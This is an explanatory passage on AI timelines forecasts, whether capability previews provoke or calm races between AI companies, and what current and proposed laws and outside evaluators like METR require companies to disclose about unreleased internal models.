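AI Futures Project used Anthropic's surveys but adjusted the growth rate they implied. The reported speed-up in coding had risen from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months, so the gain above normal speed had doubled about every two months. The group lengthened that doubling time to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's forecast timelines had shortened only slightly.

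*Over eight months of progress in two* considers a less cautious reading, in which the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview marked a lasting change in pace. If the length of tasks that models could complete had begun to double every month, models would have been doing five-year projects by the end of 2026. The essay calls this unlikely and says Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. Opus 4.7 was close to the old trend line, which supports that view, though Anthropic might have had too little time to use Mythos Preview in building Opus 4.7.

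### Do previews calm a race or speed it up?

Previews can make a rival more or less likely to cut corners, depending on what it would have done without them. In the first row of the table, B's estimate that A is well ahead starts at 0.3, then rises to 0.56 if A announces results or falls to 0.18 if A stays silent. If B is relaxed and cuts corners to catch up only when its estimate exceeds 0.4, it would not do so without previews. With them, it cuts corners in the 32% of cases when A announces something. If B is nervous and its threshold is 0.25, it would cut corners without previews. With them, A's silence reassures it, so it cuts corners only in the same 32% of cases.

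The nervous company benefits from previews only if they are informative. When heavy compute makes striking results easy to get, B's estimate after silence is 0.26, still above the nervous company's limit, so that company races whatever A does. The relaxed company should ignore an announcement that raises its estimate only to 0.34. But if it doesn't know about the compute and takes the headline result at face value, it will race after every announcement, and A now makes one 53% of the time. Previews with undisclosed conditions are therefore the most likely to cause an unnecessary race.

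This example assumes that companies speed up when they think they are behind. A company might instead give up on a contest it expects to lose, or slow down after learning that it leads. There is little evidence from real companies. OpenAI's rush to work on the Navier–Stokes problem began with rumours rather than an announcement, so staying silent doesn't prevent a race if the news leaks.

Charnock and colleagues see a particular danger in publishing how a company divides its computing power. Rivals who learned that a competitor had moved a large share to internal use might feel forced to speed up their own automated research. The paper recommends giving such figures to regulators or to outside experts under confidentiality agreements when publication could worsen a race. Publishing safety information may have the opposite effect, because a company that publicly shows good practice puts pressure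 on others to match it.

Confidential disclosure would avoid provoking a relaxed rival, but it would not reassure a nervous one. An outside evaluator of the kind Fudenberg and Koh suggest could reassure the nervous rival by confirming that neither company has broken an agreement, without revealing methods or scores. A preview is a poor substitute because companies don't use previews to show that they have no secret lead.

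### What must companies reveal before release?

Current laws give governments a little information about unreleased models and give rivals almost none. The table draws mainly on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which compares two US state laws, the European Union's rules and a proposed US federal law.

| Law | What it requires for unreleased models | Who receives it |
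|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | State officials |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model meets, or will meet, a threshold for training compute | European Commission |
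| Federal AIREA bill (proposed) | Code, data and model weights, if officials ask | Federal officials |

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a developer may propose another reasonable schedule for California's summaries instead of submitting them quarterly. *SB 53* lets companies submit them confidentially and exempts them from the state's public-records law. The first document the law guarantees the public is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before it releases a new model, when rivals are about to get access anyway. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the report includes a summary of the model's capabilities and the results of risk assessments.

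Officials don't learn much more than the public about how good a hidden model is. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York ask for summaries, not the underlying test data, and that neither state has an independent way to check the summaries. Both states' laws leave important terms such as "extensively" undefined, and neither specifies which changes to an internal model require a new report before the next one is due. New York requires developers to register themselves, but not their internal systems.

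The European rule applies earliest. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice could therefore be due while the model is still in training. But compute is only a rough guide to ability, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably covers a company that puts a system into service for its own use, unless the sole purpose is scientific research. A company that uses a hidden model to build its next one could dispute whether that exception applies to it. The detailed report on a model is due only when the model goes on the market.

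The proposed federal law would give officials the most information, but they would first have to know which company to ask and could enforce the rules only after a system was released. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where companies submit drug trial plans before the trial begins.

Outside evaluators sometimes see more than governments do. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a risk assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that METR did before OpenAI released the model, and METR published a summary. Such work is voluntary, and the company decides which model the evaluators see. In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) limits the review to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, which excludes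 Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic's staff had been using since February.

METR plans to assess whole companies at regular intervals instead of one model at a time, which would make it harder to miss a strong internal model. Charnock and colleagues similarly propose benchmarking internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. If every company had to report on a fixed schedule, rivals could no longer infer anything from a company's decision to announce a result, and could concentrate on the score. They would still need to know how the company obtained it. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that the best models may soon be too good for the benchmarks they suggest.
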